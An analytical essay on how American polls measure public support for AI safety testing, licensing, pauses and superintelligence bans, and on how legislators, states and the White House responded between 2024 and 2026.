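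A pause in training or a ban on superintelligence would break a more basic limit on state power. People may generally do whatever the law does not forbid, and the state usually steps in when a particular activity has caused harm or clearly might. A pause would stop every company that trains advanced models, including the careful ones, because of what future systems might do. An enforced treaty would also give foreign governments some control over what American companies may build.

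People who tell pollsters they support a pause have also not necessarily agreed to let a president impose one under emergency powers, without a vote in Congress. Pollsters rarely specify who would order the pause.

### Testing, licences and liability

The mildest measures have the widest support. In a June 2026 AI Policy Institute poll of 1,007 likely voters, 71% supported mandatory safety testing before release and 13% opposed it. Fewer supported federal government testing for national-security risks, with 59% in favor and 23% opposed. The item closest to disclosure was protection for employees who report dangers at AI companies, which 68% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans supported. None of these measures would exceed the normal limits on government power, since American law already requires safety tests of many products and protects some whistleblowers.

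A licence would go further because a company would need permission before releasing a model. In the same survey, 68% preferred a formal review like the one for new drugs, and 20% preferred a light touch. About three quarters of adults in a 2025 Future of Life Institute poll supported regulating AI "like pharmaceuticals with extensive testing before deployment". Drug companies cannot sell a medicine until the government approves it, so anyone who took the comparison literally was endorsing a licence. But some people may have understood only that someone would check the models, and a reviewer does not necessarily have the power to block a release. When the AI Policy Institute asked only about a formal review before release, 65% were in favour and 19% against.

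Licensing would be new for AI, since companies mostly release software without asking anyone's permission. But Americans have long accepted licensing for medicines.

Support for liability is harder to judge, because the closest evidence comes from a question about safety standards. The AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between mandatory standards and no regulation, with users responsible for any illegal activity under the second option. The standards were chosen by 78% and no regulation by 8%. Voters evidently disliked leaving everything to users, but the standards were meant to prevent bioweapons and loss of control, which may have mattered more to them. The result therefore does not show how many want victims to be able to sue AI companies.

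Suing over harm is a normal use of the courts, and a liability law would look extraordinary only if it punished companies for acts that were lawful at the time. In that respect, liability is milder than a licence. But because no one could sue after an extinction, liability is a poor remedy for that risk.

### Pausing and slowing down

The signatories of the March 2023 letter wanted a six-month pause, and YouGov found 57% to 61% support for one that spring. DailyAI's *The public would prefer slower AI development, poll reveals* (2023) described another YouGov poll, conducted that August for the AI Policy Institute, in which most adults wanted slower development. *Time* magazine later cited polling by the same institute in which 82% preferred to slow AI down, and 75% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans wanted American policy to keep AI from quickly reaching superhuman capabilities.

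The argument over the pace of AI development returned in 2026. An open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared in July, and in September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a blog post in favour of a slowdown, which Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported. Pollsters then asked voters about a slowdown in several ways and got very different results.

The highest figure came from Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm that asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules, and would ban superintelligence permanently. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 68% supported the proposal, including 63% of Republicans, and 25% opposed it. The question combined a temporary pause with a permanent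 ban, so we can't tell which part people supported.

A week or so later, Politico and the London firm Public First found only 48% in favour of a pause. Blaze News (2026) reports that 31% of the 2,064 adults surveyed wanted development to continue and 22% did not know. Trump voters were almost evenly divided, with 44% for a pause and 40% for continuing.

When the Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options that September, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted the development of powerful AI to stop until someone could evaluate its safety. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

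Much of the spread probably comes from the choices each poll offered. Data for Progress asked for a yes or no to one bill. In the Politico poll, people could say that AI was already advanced enough and needed a pause, that more powerful models would bring large benefits, or that they did not know. Leaving out the undecided, 61% supported a pause in that poll and 73% supported the bill, a gap of 12 points instead of 20. In the Quinnipiac poll, people who preferred a pause to doing nothing could choose a slowdown instead, and many presumably did.

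At least 77% of Quinnipiac's respondents therefore wanted AI companies to slow down or stop, but "slow down" could mean several things. Companies could slow down voluntarily, Congress could slow them by requiring tests, or the government could limit the computing power they use. Only the last is close to an extraordinary measure. People could therefore choose "slow down", the most popular answer about pace, whether they favored ordinary or emergency measures.

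These polls cannot show whether "Pacing the Frontier" changed anyone's mind, because the pollsters did not ask the same questions before July. When Public First did its interviews, from 13 to 15 September, several current and former AI researchers were in the news warning that the technology could kill everyone. That may have briefly raised support for a pause.

The American result is similar to those in other countries. The Ukrainian-language site Irtafax (2026) reports that Public First asked the same question in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, polling more than 2,000 people in each country. Across all six countries, 45% to 51% supported a pause and 31% to 40% supported continuing.

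### Banning superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists signatories as different as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump.

Three days earlier the institute had published its Bryson Gillette poll of 2,000 adults in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). In the poll, 64% thought companies should either never develop superhuman AI or not develop it until they could prove it safe and controllable. About 30% chose never, so roughly 34% would have allowed it with that proof.

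Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told reporters that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", according to Fortune (2025). He apparently subtracted from 100% the 5% who wanted development as quickly as possible. But the institute's full results show that the other 95% included 16% whose views Bryson Gillette classed as ambiguous and about 11% who would have let companies develop superhuman AI through normal business processes, so the 64% is a fairer summary.

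People's answers may also have depended on what they read beforehand. Bryson Gillette described superhuman AI as able to "anticipate and outmaneuver human organizations" and told respondents that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within weeks. It added that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks. Some explanation was unavoidable, since few people have a settled view of a technology that does not exist, but many respondents probably based their answers on this description.

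The same respondents also rated several approaches to AI one at a time. An immediate pause until companies could prove safety had 64% support. At least as many people supported regulating AI "like software", so at least 28% of adults backed both. That combination is odd because most software needs no official approval. People who support a pause when rating each approach separately may be just as happy with a much milder policy.

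The clearest test of support for a ban comes from the AI Policy Institute, which compared the same proposal with two alternatives. The ban would have covered any system more powerful than today's until research proved such systems safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. Support for the ban fell by about two thirds when voters could choose standards instead, which suggests that most of its supporters mainly wanted some rules.

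However, 82% of the same voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show that they can control it. This does not necessarily contradict the 21%, because the ban would also have stopped models only slightly better than current ones. A voter could reasonably want to forbid superintelligence but allow next year's chatbot. Agreeing with a statement is also easier than choosing between two policies.

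Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters a simpler question in late September 2026. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Opposing something is weaker than wanting it to be illegal, since a person can disapprove of gambling, for example, without wanting to ban it.

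People who back a ban also usually haven't heard what it would involve. After the October 2025 statement, the policy writer Dean Ball objected that its signatories had not explained how a moratorium would work. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a public consensus can motivate people to work out the details, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. That makes sense for a campaign, but it is less convincing for a government that wants to claim the public's consent. A ban would probably mean inspecting private data centers and prosecuting researchers, and people who like the goal might not accept those methods.

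### Acting with other countries

An enforced treaty is the strongest measure, but pollsters have mostly asked about looser kinds of cooperation. In the Fox News poll of May 2026, 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation and 49% wanted it to act independently, a gap within the three-point margin of error. About six in ten Democrats preferred coordination, and about the same share of Republicans preferred to act alone.

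The AI Policy Institute found somewhat more support, 55% to 26%, for coordinating with allies on AI standards. But an effective treaty would need the agreement of China, which is not an ally. Adding Chinese officials, inspections and penalties to the question would probably not increase support.

Support is higher elsewhere. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between made-up packages of rules, to estimate how much each feature matters on its own.

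People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. International rules would require agreement from the American and Chinese governments, whose publics favored such rules least. The researchers note similar patterns in trade and environmental politics, where people's preferences tend to follow their country's competitive position.

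### When a cost is named

Most people still choose caution when pollsters mention that it would slow AI down. In a 2025 Gallup poll, about 80% wanted the government to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans. Another 9% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible at the expense of those rules, and 11% were unsure. In the May 2026 Fox News poll, 80% put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation.

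Some questions instead mention a drawback of developing AI quickly. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 23% of Americans wanted companies to develop AI quickly even if that led to mistakes. Few people favour mistakes, and the result might have been closer if the question had mentioned a cure that slower development would delay by years.

Falling behind China is a more serious drawback, and the results depend on how plainly the question states it. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 80% of voters preferred a careful approach to AI, and 20% preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Some of the 80% may have assumed that the United States could be careful and still keep its lead. Public First asked more bluntly, and Irtafax reports that nearly half of Trump voters thought the country must not fall behind in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

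When people rate each goal separately, fewer call competing with China important. According to the Los Angeles Times, about eight in ten adults in AP-NORC's autumn poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) also gives about eight in ten for protecting American workers. Respondents did not have to choose between goals, so the ratings do not show what people would do if they believed that a pause would give China the lead.

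Jobs are a weak argument against restrictions, because many people think AI threatens them. In the Future of Life Institute poll, 61% called mass unemployment a good reason not to build expert-level AI, meaning AI that matches skilled professionals across many tasks. Growth and medicine might be better arguments, since 70% called faster economic growth a good reason to build it and 83% said the same of curing diseases. Opponents of a pause could probably reduce support for one by asking people to choose between a pause and a cure for cancer, though that question would be about as slanted as one that mentioned only extinction.

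The conjoint experiment gives a more cautious estimate of how much safety matters. Across the seven countries, people were 12 points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first, so the safety-first proposals won about 56% of the time, far below 80%. Some of the difference may come from the method, since people weighed three features at once and some pairs may have had the same aim on both sides. Still, safety affected people's choices about four times as much as whether government or companies were in charge, or whether the rules were international.

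### Who should act

Voters seem to agree on caution, and most want government to enforce it, but they disagree about which part of government should. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, no single overseer drew 30%, but Congress, the states and the president together drew 61%, against 28% for the industry. Six months later, the AI Policy Institute offered only two options, and a similar share, 62%, chose government-led standards over company-led ones.

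The disagreement still matters for an emergency, because a specific authority has to declare one. The AI Policy Institute found that half of voters wanted states to regulate AI until Congress passed a federal law, 20% wanted states to set their own rules indefinitely, and 16% wanted to bar states from regulating it. The first two options would leave power spread across many governments, whereas a national pause would have to concentrate it.

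In a May 2026 Fox News poll, 54% of respondents thought technology companies should have a great deal of responsibility for AI, slightly more than the 51% who said so of the federal government. Yet 74% told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The Fox News respondents may have meant that companies should answer for what they build, not that they should write the rules.

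Adults in the Future of Life Institute poll put international scientific organizations first, and government agencies second, among those who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. But no scientific body has the power to stop a company, so a pause would still need a government to enforce it.

Distrust of government may therefore limit support for stronger measures. Bullock and colleagues used the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which is nationally representative of the United States, to compare support for slowing AI with support for banning advanced systems. People who trusted government more, or saw AI as riskier, were more likely to support both. Those who trusted AI companies were less likely to support restrictions. These are correlations in a single survey, but they suggest that warnings about AI might not be enough to win over someone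 who fears the technology and the government equally.

### Who paid for the poll

Several of the highest figures come from organizations that campaign for the measures they asked about. The Future of Life Institute published its poll with its own call for a ban, and the AI Policy Institute campaigns for safety rules. Data for Progress works mainly for progressive causes and asked about a bill by two progressive politicians. Fox News uses a Democratic and a Republican polling firm together, which gives some protection against slanted questions.

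| Measure | Campaigning organization or aligned pollster | News organization or university |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules | 71% for mandatory testing before release (AI Policy Institute, June 2026) | 86% for independent standards, even if AI slows (Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026) |
| Pause | 64% for an immediate pause until proven safe (Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025); 68% for a pause with a ban on superintelligence (Data for Progress, September 2026) | 48% for a pause (Politico, September 2026); 30% for stopping until safety can be evaluated (Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026) |
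| Working with other countries | 55% for coordinating with allies on standards (AI Policy Institute, June 2026) | 51% for coordinating with other countries (Fox News, May 2026) |

Quinnipiac found even more support for safety rules than campaigners did, so the campaigners did not exaggerate it. But only campaigners and pollsters aligned with them found majorities for a pause. The campaigners need not have done anything improper, because a yes-or-no question about one proposal tends to produce a higher figure than a question with a middle option. The organization paying for a poll usually decides which kind to ask. An AI company could just as easily commission a poll that described a pause as losing to China.

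The AI Policy Institute also published the result in which a ban got only 21%, along with the full wording of its questions, which makes its survey more useful than most. But the institute argues for mandatory standards in its report, and standards won every comparison in the poll, so the poll should not be treated as neutral between standards and a ban.

### How firm the majority is

A majority clearly supports government review of powerful models before release, and probably a licence too. That support is fairly firm, since it holds across question wordings and political parties, and even if review would slow development. It is weaker among the young. In AI Policy Institute polling, 50% of voters aged 18 to 34 preferred required review to voluntary review, compared with 65% of all voters.

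A majority supports a pause or ban on AI when the alternative is no rules, or when the question offers no middle option. Support falls well below half when people can choose a slowdown or safety standards instead. There is no comparable majority for binding agreements with other countries, and very few people want the president to be in charge of AI. The public might accept a pause that Congress passed after other rules had failed, but there is little sign that people want to start with one.

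People also don't have to give anything up to support a measure in a poll. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* reports that nearly three quarters of voters in a Quinnipiac poll said they would be more likely to back a candidate who supported stricter guardrails for AI. In an election, that candidate would also have views on taxes, abortion and prices, and few voters put AI ahead of those.

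The most useful result for someone seeking an emergency mandate is probably that 82% said companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can control it. Those voters set a condition for the future and did not ask anyone to stop work now. If a company announced that it was about to build such a system without knowing how to control it, a government could fairly cite that majority as a reason to step in. The government would find it much harder to cite the same majority against the models companies are training today.

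## How lawmakers respond to agreement without pressure

Elected officials have to decide that public support for controlling AI matters before a government can act on it. Most Americans want AI regulated, but so few vote on the issue that a legislator can usually ignore the majority safely. Political scientists have studied how politicians treat opinions like this one, and since 2024 a governor, the Senate, several states and the White House have each had to respond to it.

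### Opinions that might matter later

*The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), by the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold, explains why legislators worry about voters who are not watching them. According to adambrown.info's notes on the book, members of Congress first identify every group that might care about a decision, whether or not it is paying attention. They estimate what each group wants, or would want if it learned of the decision, and how strongly. Then they estimate how likely each group is to find out and care.

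Suppose a representative with 300,000 voters in her district is considering a vote to stop states from regulating AI. If 58% of them want strict regulation, 174,000 would probably dislike that vote once they heard about it. Perhaps 3% of those, or 5,220, would stop voting for her because of it. If she sees a one in four chance that a rival will publicize the vote, she should expect to lose about 1,300 votes. She could still win a safe seat after losing that many, but perhaps not a close one.

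Arnold also argued that voters punish legislators for effects they can trace to those legislators. Voters have to notice the effect, connect it with a government action, and see that their own representative contributed. A recorded vote for an unpopular bill makes this easy. When a popular bill dies in committee, most members never have to vote against it, so voters have little to blame them for. Quiet opinion should therefore be more likely to stop legislators from doing unpopular things than to make them do popular ones.

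Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2010) examines the rules on corporate takeovers in Japan and several European countries. Culpepper found that company managers usually got the rules they wanted as long as the subject stayed obscure, because politicians relied on their expertise and few voters followed the details. Managers lost much of this advantage when an issue became prominent and politicians could win votes by opposing them.

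V. O. Key's *Public Opinion and American Democracy* (1961) is more encouraging for advocates of AI regulation. Key described a "permissive consensus", a broad agreement that government may act in some area, without any demand that it do so. Leaders can then act with little fear of a backlash, or leave the matter alone. Key also wrote about latent opinion, attitudes that events or campaigns could bring into politics. The political scientist John Zaller argues that leaders cannot easily shape some of these attitudes, and notes that politicians often choose not to challenge deep public attitudes such as hatred of taxes. If distrust of AI is similar, politicians may avoid going against it even when voters rarely bring it up.

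### How often policy follows opinion

Public opinion seems to affect policy more when the public gives an issue higher priority. In 2003 the sociologist Paul Burstein reviewed 30 studies and found that opinion affected policy in about three quarters of the cases where researchers had measured its effect, and that the effect was stronger on issues that mattered more to the public.

In a 2012 paper, Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated support for 39 policies in each American state and found that policy matched the majority's view only about half the time. Yet states where a policy was more popular were also much more likely to have it. Both can be true if, for example, states adopt a policy only once support passes 65%. Extra support would then make adoption more likely, but every state with support between 50% and 65% would be acting against its majority. An issue's priority was among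 the strongest influences on how often policy and opinion matched.

Legislators' votes follow the majority somewhat more often than policy does. Matsusaka (2025) found that they matched majority opinion 66% of the time, in line with other estimates. *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, a later study of seven prominent health and immigration issues, found that the mismatch between state policy and opinion had shrunk somewhat, and that states were more likely to bring a policy into line when the majority was lopsided. Support for testing AI models before release is lopsided, but the issue's low priority makes a matching policy less likely.

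Other researchers doubt that opinion has this much influence, or that priority always helps. *Democracy's Denominator* examined hundreds of issues on the American national agenda from 1947 to 2000 and found little or no relationship between opinion and policy. Many studies start from survey questions, it argues, and pollsters tend to ask about subjects already in the news, so these studies probably miss many decisions that the public never noticed. Persano's thesis on state policies between 2018 and 2022 found that abortion and gun laws responded most to changes in support, but that some obscure technical policies, including renewable energy mandates, matched majority opinion more often. Low priority therefore makes AI policy less likely to follow opinion, but does not rule it out.

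### California's vetoed bill

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, sponsored SB 1047, a bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down completely. The state's attorney general could have sued them over catastrophic harm. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill by large margins.

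In three polls of Californians that July and August, the AI Policy Institute found that between 59% and 70% supported the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, found 28% in favour and 46% against. In its question, the Chamber told respondents that the bill would create a new state agency and could cost small startups tens of millions of dollars in fines, while the institute described safety tests and liability for catastrophes. Many respondents had probably first heard of the bill from the pollster. Neither group's polling was much use for predicting how voters would react to a veto.

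OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Elon Musk supported it. After lawmakers amended it, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it covered only the most expensive models and ignored smaller ones in risky uses. The legislature did not try to override the veto.

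The case fits Culpepper's account fairly well, since organized companies beat a majority that was barely paying attention. It fits Arnold's less well, because a veto is one of the easiest political acts to trace to a governor, and Newsom still judged it safe. Term limits barred him from running for governor again, and he could answer a charge of inaction by pointing to the other AI bills he had signed that month.

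### The moratorium on state laws

In 2025 Republicans in Congress added a 10-year moratorium on state AI regulation to President Trump's tax and spending bill. States that regulated AI would have lost access to a share of $500 million in federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. AI companies had warned that state rules would slow them down, and many observers saw the provision as a victory for the companies.

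On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Eichen and colleagues reported that three months earlier 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans had favoured strict regulation of AI, so senators of both parties were voting with most of their own supporters. The researchers do not claim that opinion caused the vote.

State officials are a more obvious cause of the moratorium's defeat. Attorneys general, state legislators and 17 Republican governors publicly opposed it. Senators knew these people, and the moratorium threatened their powers. The 99 votes to remove the provision also exaggerate the opposition. Republican leaders were still revising it to win over wavering senators in the last days of debate, and Ted Cruz, its leading champion, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail. Quiet public opinion probably helped by making the provision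 awkward to defend in a recorded vote, but state officials were also actively opposing it.

Supporters of a federal override then turned to methods that did not need a vote in Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband funds. In March 2026 the White House published a framework calling for a national standard, and in July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2–0 to seek comment on a policy statement saying that federal rules already override some state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws.

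State legislators may back down from a law before a court rules on it. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and both Musk's AI company, xAI, and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026 the governor signed a replacement that relies mainly on notice to consumers and, in EPIC's view, removes important testing requirements.

Proposals in Congress to preempt state AI laws, or override them with federal law, became milder. The original proposal was a 10-year ban on nearly every kind of state AI regulation. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June 2026 House draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Later that month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would stop states from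 imposing new duties on AI developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

### The laws that states did pass

Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns. It has no shutdown requirement and nothing like the liability rules in SB 1047. That December, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Democratic state assemblyman Alex Bores, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

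These laws fit Key's permissive consensus, because no mass movement demanded them and governors who wanted to act on AI could do so without much risk. They also fit Culpepper's pattern, because they left out the parts that companies had fought hardest. But the industry does not always win. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, asked Connecticut's governor in May 2026 to veto a broad AI bill, and he signed it anyway. The association counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law.

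A bill resembling California's failed in Utah in 2026. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google employee, proposed the bill, which would have required public safety plans and incident reports within 15 days and given whistleblowers the right to sue. A House committee approved it without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate. Few Utahns are likely to have heard about the letter, and senators never had to cast a recorded vote against an AI safety bill.

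In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote. This suggests that a Republican can oppose the White House on AI without losing his party's voters, though it does not show that they rewarded him for the bill. He told a Washington conference in December that he would bring the bill back (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

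### The White House accord

In late September 2026, after a summer of incidents involving AI agents, President Trump announced that Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had agreed to voluntary safety principles. The companies would, for example, work with independent auditors who assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended. The accord states no consequences for companies that don't comply, according to Reuters.

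A Reuters/Ipsos poll over the next six days found that 57% of registered voters, including a third of Republicans, thought the Trump administration had not taken the risks of AI seriously enough or at all. The figure for Congress was 54%. If the accord was meant to reassure the public, it had not done so within a week, although many respondents may not have heard of it.

The accord gave the president an answer to questions about AI safety and placed almost no burden on the companies. If people had cared more about the subject, they might have asked what would happen to a company that broke its promise. Still, their quiet worry may have had some effect, since there might have been no accord if they had cared less.

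### Blocking and starting

The table compares what the majority seems to have wanted in each episode with what it got. "Start" means the majority wanted a new rule, and "block" means it opposed a proposed change.

| Episode | Majority wanted to | Outcome | Did the majority get its way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Start | Governor vetoed it | No |
| Moratorium on state laws, 2025 | Block | Senate removed it, 99–1 | Yes |
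| Federal attempts to override state laws, 2025–26 | Block | An executive order and agency action, but no statute | In part |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act, 2025 | Start | Passed in milder forms | In part |
| Utah's HB 286, 2026 | Start | Died in the state Senate | No |
| White House accord, 2026 | Start | Voluntary principles without penalties | Barely |

The only clear victory came from blocking something, as Arnold's argument predicts. But six episodes are too few to settle this, and people wrote about these six because they were prominent. In American government, blocking is also easier for everyone. A federal law has to pass both houses and escape a veto, so an opponent needs to stop it at only one of those steps. The companies that opposed SB 1047 had the same advantage as the moratorium's opponents a year later.

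Quiet agreement may therefore have no special power to block bills, beyond adding some weight to whichever side is already using the system's many opportunities to stop them. It evidently cannot supply the persistence needed to get a bill through every stage, which came from Wiener in California and from Bores in New York.

None of these outcomes was extraordinary. California and New York passed disclosure rules by ordinary votes, the Senate deleted a clause from a budget bill, and the accord is not binding. The executive order came closest, because the president was trying to curb state laws after Congress had refused to. But presidents routinely issue executive orders, and courts can strike them down. The order was also meant to remove restrictions on AI, whereas an emergency measure against AI would add them.

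### Money in the 2026 elections

In August 2025, AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The network wants a single, light federal framework for AI in place of state laws. It has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. According to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), it is modeled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent heavily in 2024 to reward friends in both parties and punish opponents.

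Its main opponent is Public First, an American political network (not the London polling firm of the same name) that supports candidates who want stricter rules. According to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, half of the $80 million raised by its affiliate Public First Action came from Anthropic, an AI developer. Much of the organized pressure for regulation in 2026 therefore came from within the industry, so legislators who noticed that pressure were not necessarily hearing from the worried majority.

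Leading the Future began with a run of primary victories. It spent $1.4 million on four Texas Republicans who all won or reached a runoff, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. It also supported Obernolte in his California primary. Primaries suit such spending because fewer people vote and many candidates are unknown. The network reasoned that money did more in primaries to make candidates known and shape their approach to AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

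The network's best-known target was Bores, who ran for Congress in Manhattan. It spent about $8 million against him, Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost the Democratic primary in June. Since the side that spent more lost, the race doesn't prove that industry money beats public opinion. But other state lawmakers saw the network go after the author of an AI law, and fear of being targeted too might discourage them from writing one, even if the money did not decide the race.

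The victory had drawbacks for the winners. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation after many OpenAI employees objected. The network's only named Democratic donor, Ron Conway, said in October that he would not give again. Both networks largely withdrew from contested races in the general election. HR NEWS cites an Intercept analysis that found the networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries and that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

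| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter rules |
| Spending in the 2026 cycle | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress it supported | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | At least 41 (85%) | 10 (59%) |

The difference in success rates is weak evidence of which message voters preferred, because Leading the Future mostly supported candidates in safe seats. Groups linked to it spent $4.8 million in the final weeks supporting Senator Darline Graham, a Republican in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points, and she lost. Two of its House candidates in contested races, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, also lost. Wiener won a seat in Congress, as did Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's original AI law.

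Winning candidates do not always do what their backers want, either. The network spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who was elected governor of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI regulation, which the network opposed. Donalds presumably made the calculation Arnold described and judged that Florida's voters mattered more to him than the network did.

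### What officials think voters want

Legislators' decisions depend on what they think voters want, and they may be wrong. In the spring 2026 survey by Punchbowl News, 6% of senior congressional staff put AI and data centers among voters' top three issues. Democratic and Republican staff hardly differed on this, at 7% and 5%, but they differed widely on healthcare, at 55% and 20%.

The staff's estimate was close to what The Argument found a few weeks later, when 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. Staff who understand voters' priorities this well may also know how worried the public is and discount it, which would count against the suggestion advocates sometimes make that politicians would act if they knew about the worry. The estimate was a poorer guide to November, when over half of voters told exit pollsters that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their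 vote.

Many officials also share the public's support for regulating AI. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed about 500 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in 2022 and again in 2023. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. Yet 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought they were unlikely to have to make any in the next few years. Like the public, these officials mostly expected someone else to write the rules. State and federal legislators may differ, and the survey is now three years old.

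### The Congress elected in November

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Several of them treated the result as a mandate to act on AI. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called the result an "early tremor" of a larger upheaval, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*. Senator Ed Markey promised technology executives a flood of subpoenas. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia mocked executives for building bunkers while they warn that their own products might cause human extinction.

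The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally opposes new regulation, was more cautious. It answered "maybe" to the question of whether AI had shaped voters' choices, and cited an October poll by The New York Times and Siena in which under 1% of the electorate named AI and data centers as the most important issue in their vote. Cato may well be right about the voters, but legislators' behaviour depends more on what they believe about the election. Wertman and Kaunert count a public as a political audience when leaders think they need its agreement. By that standard, Americans were closer to being an audience for AI policy after November than before, even if their priorities had not changed.

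A month later, members of Congress had mostly made promises. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but that some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer had not given a view on the joint committee. More than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction.

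Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that state laws stricter than the federal one would survive. Obernolte has not endorsed the changes, and she may go ahead without him. Keeping the stricter state laws would probably please most voters, who like state regulation, but it would make the bill harder to pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto from Trump would take 67 senators and, if every member voted, 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans.

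Some of the pending bills would go beyond ordinary regulation. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary issue an "emergency order" suspending the development or use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. The Sanders and Casar bill for a pause is also pending.

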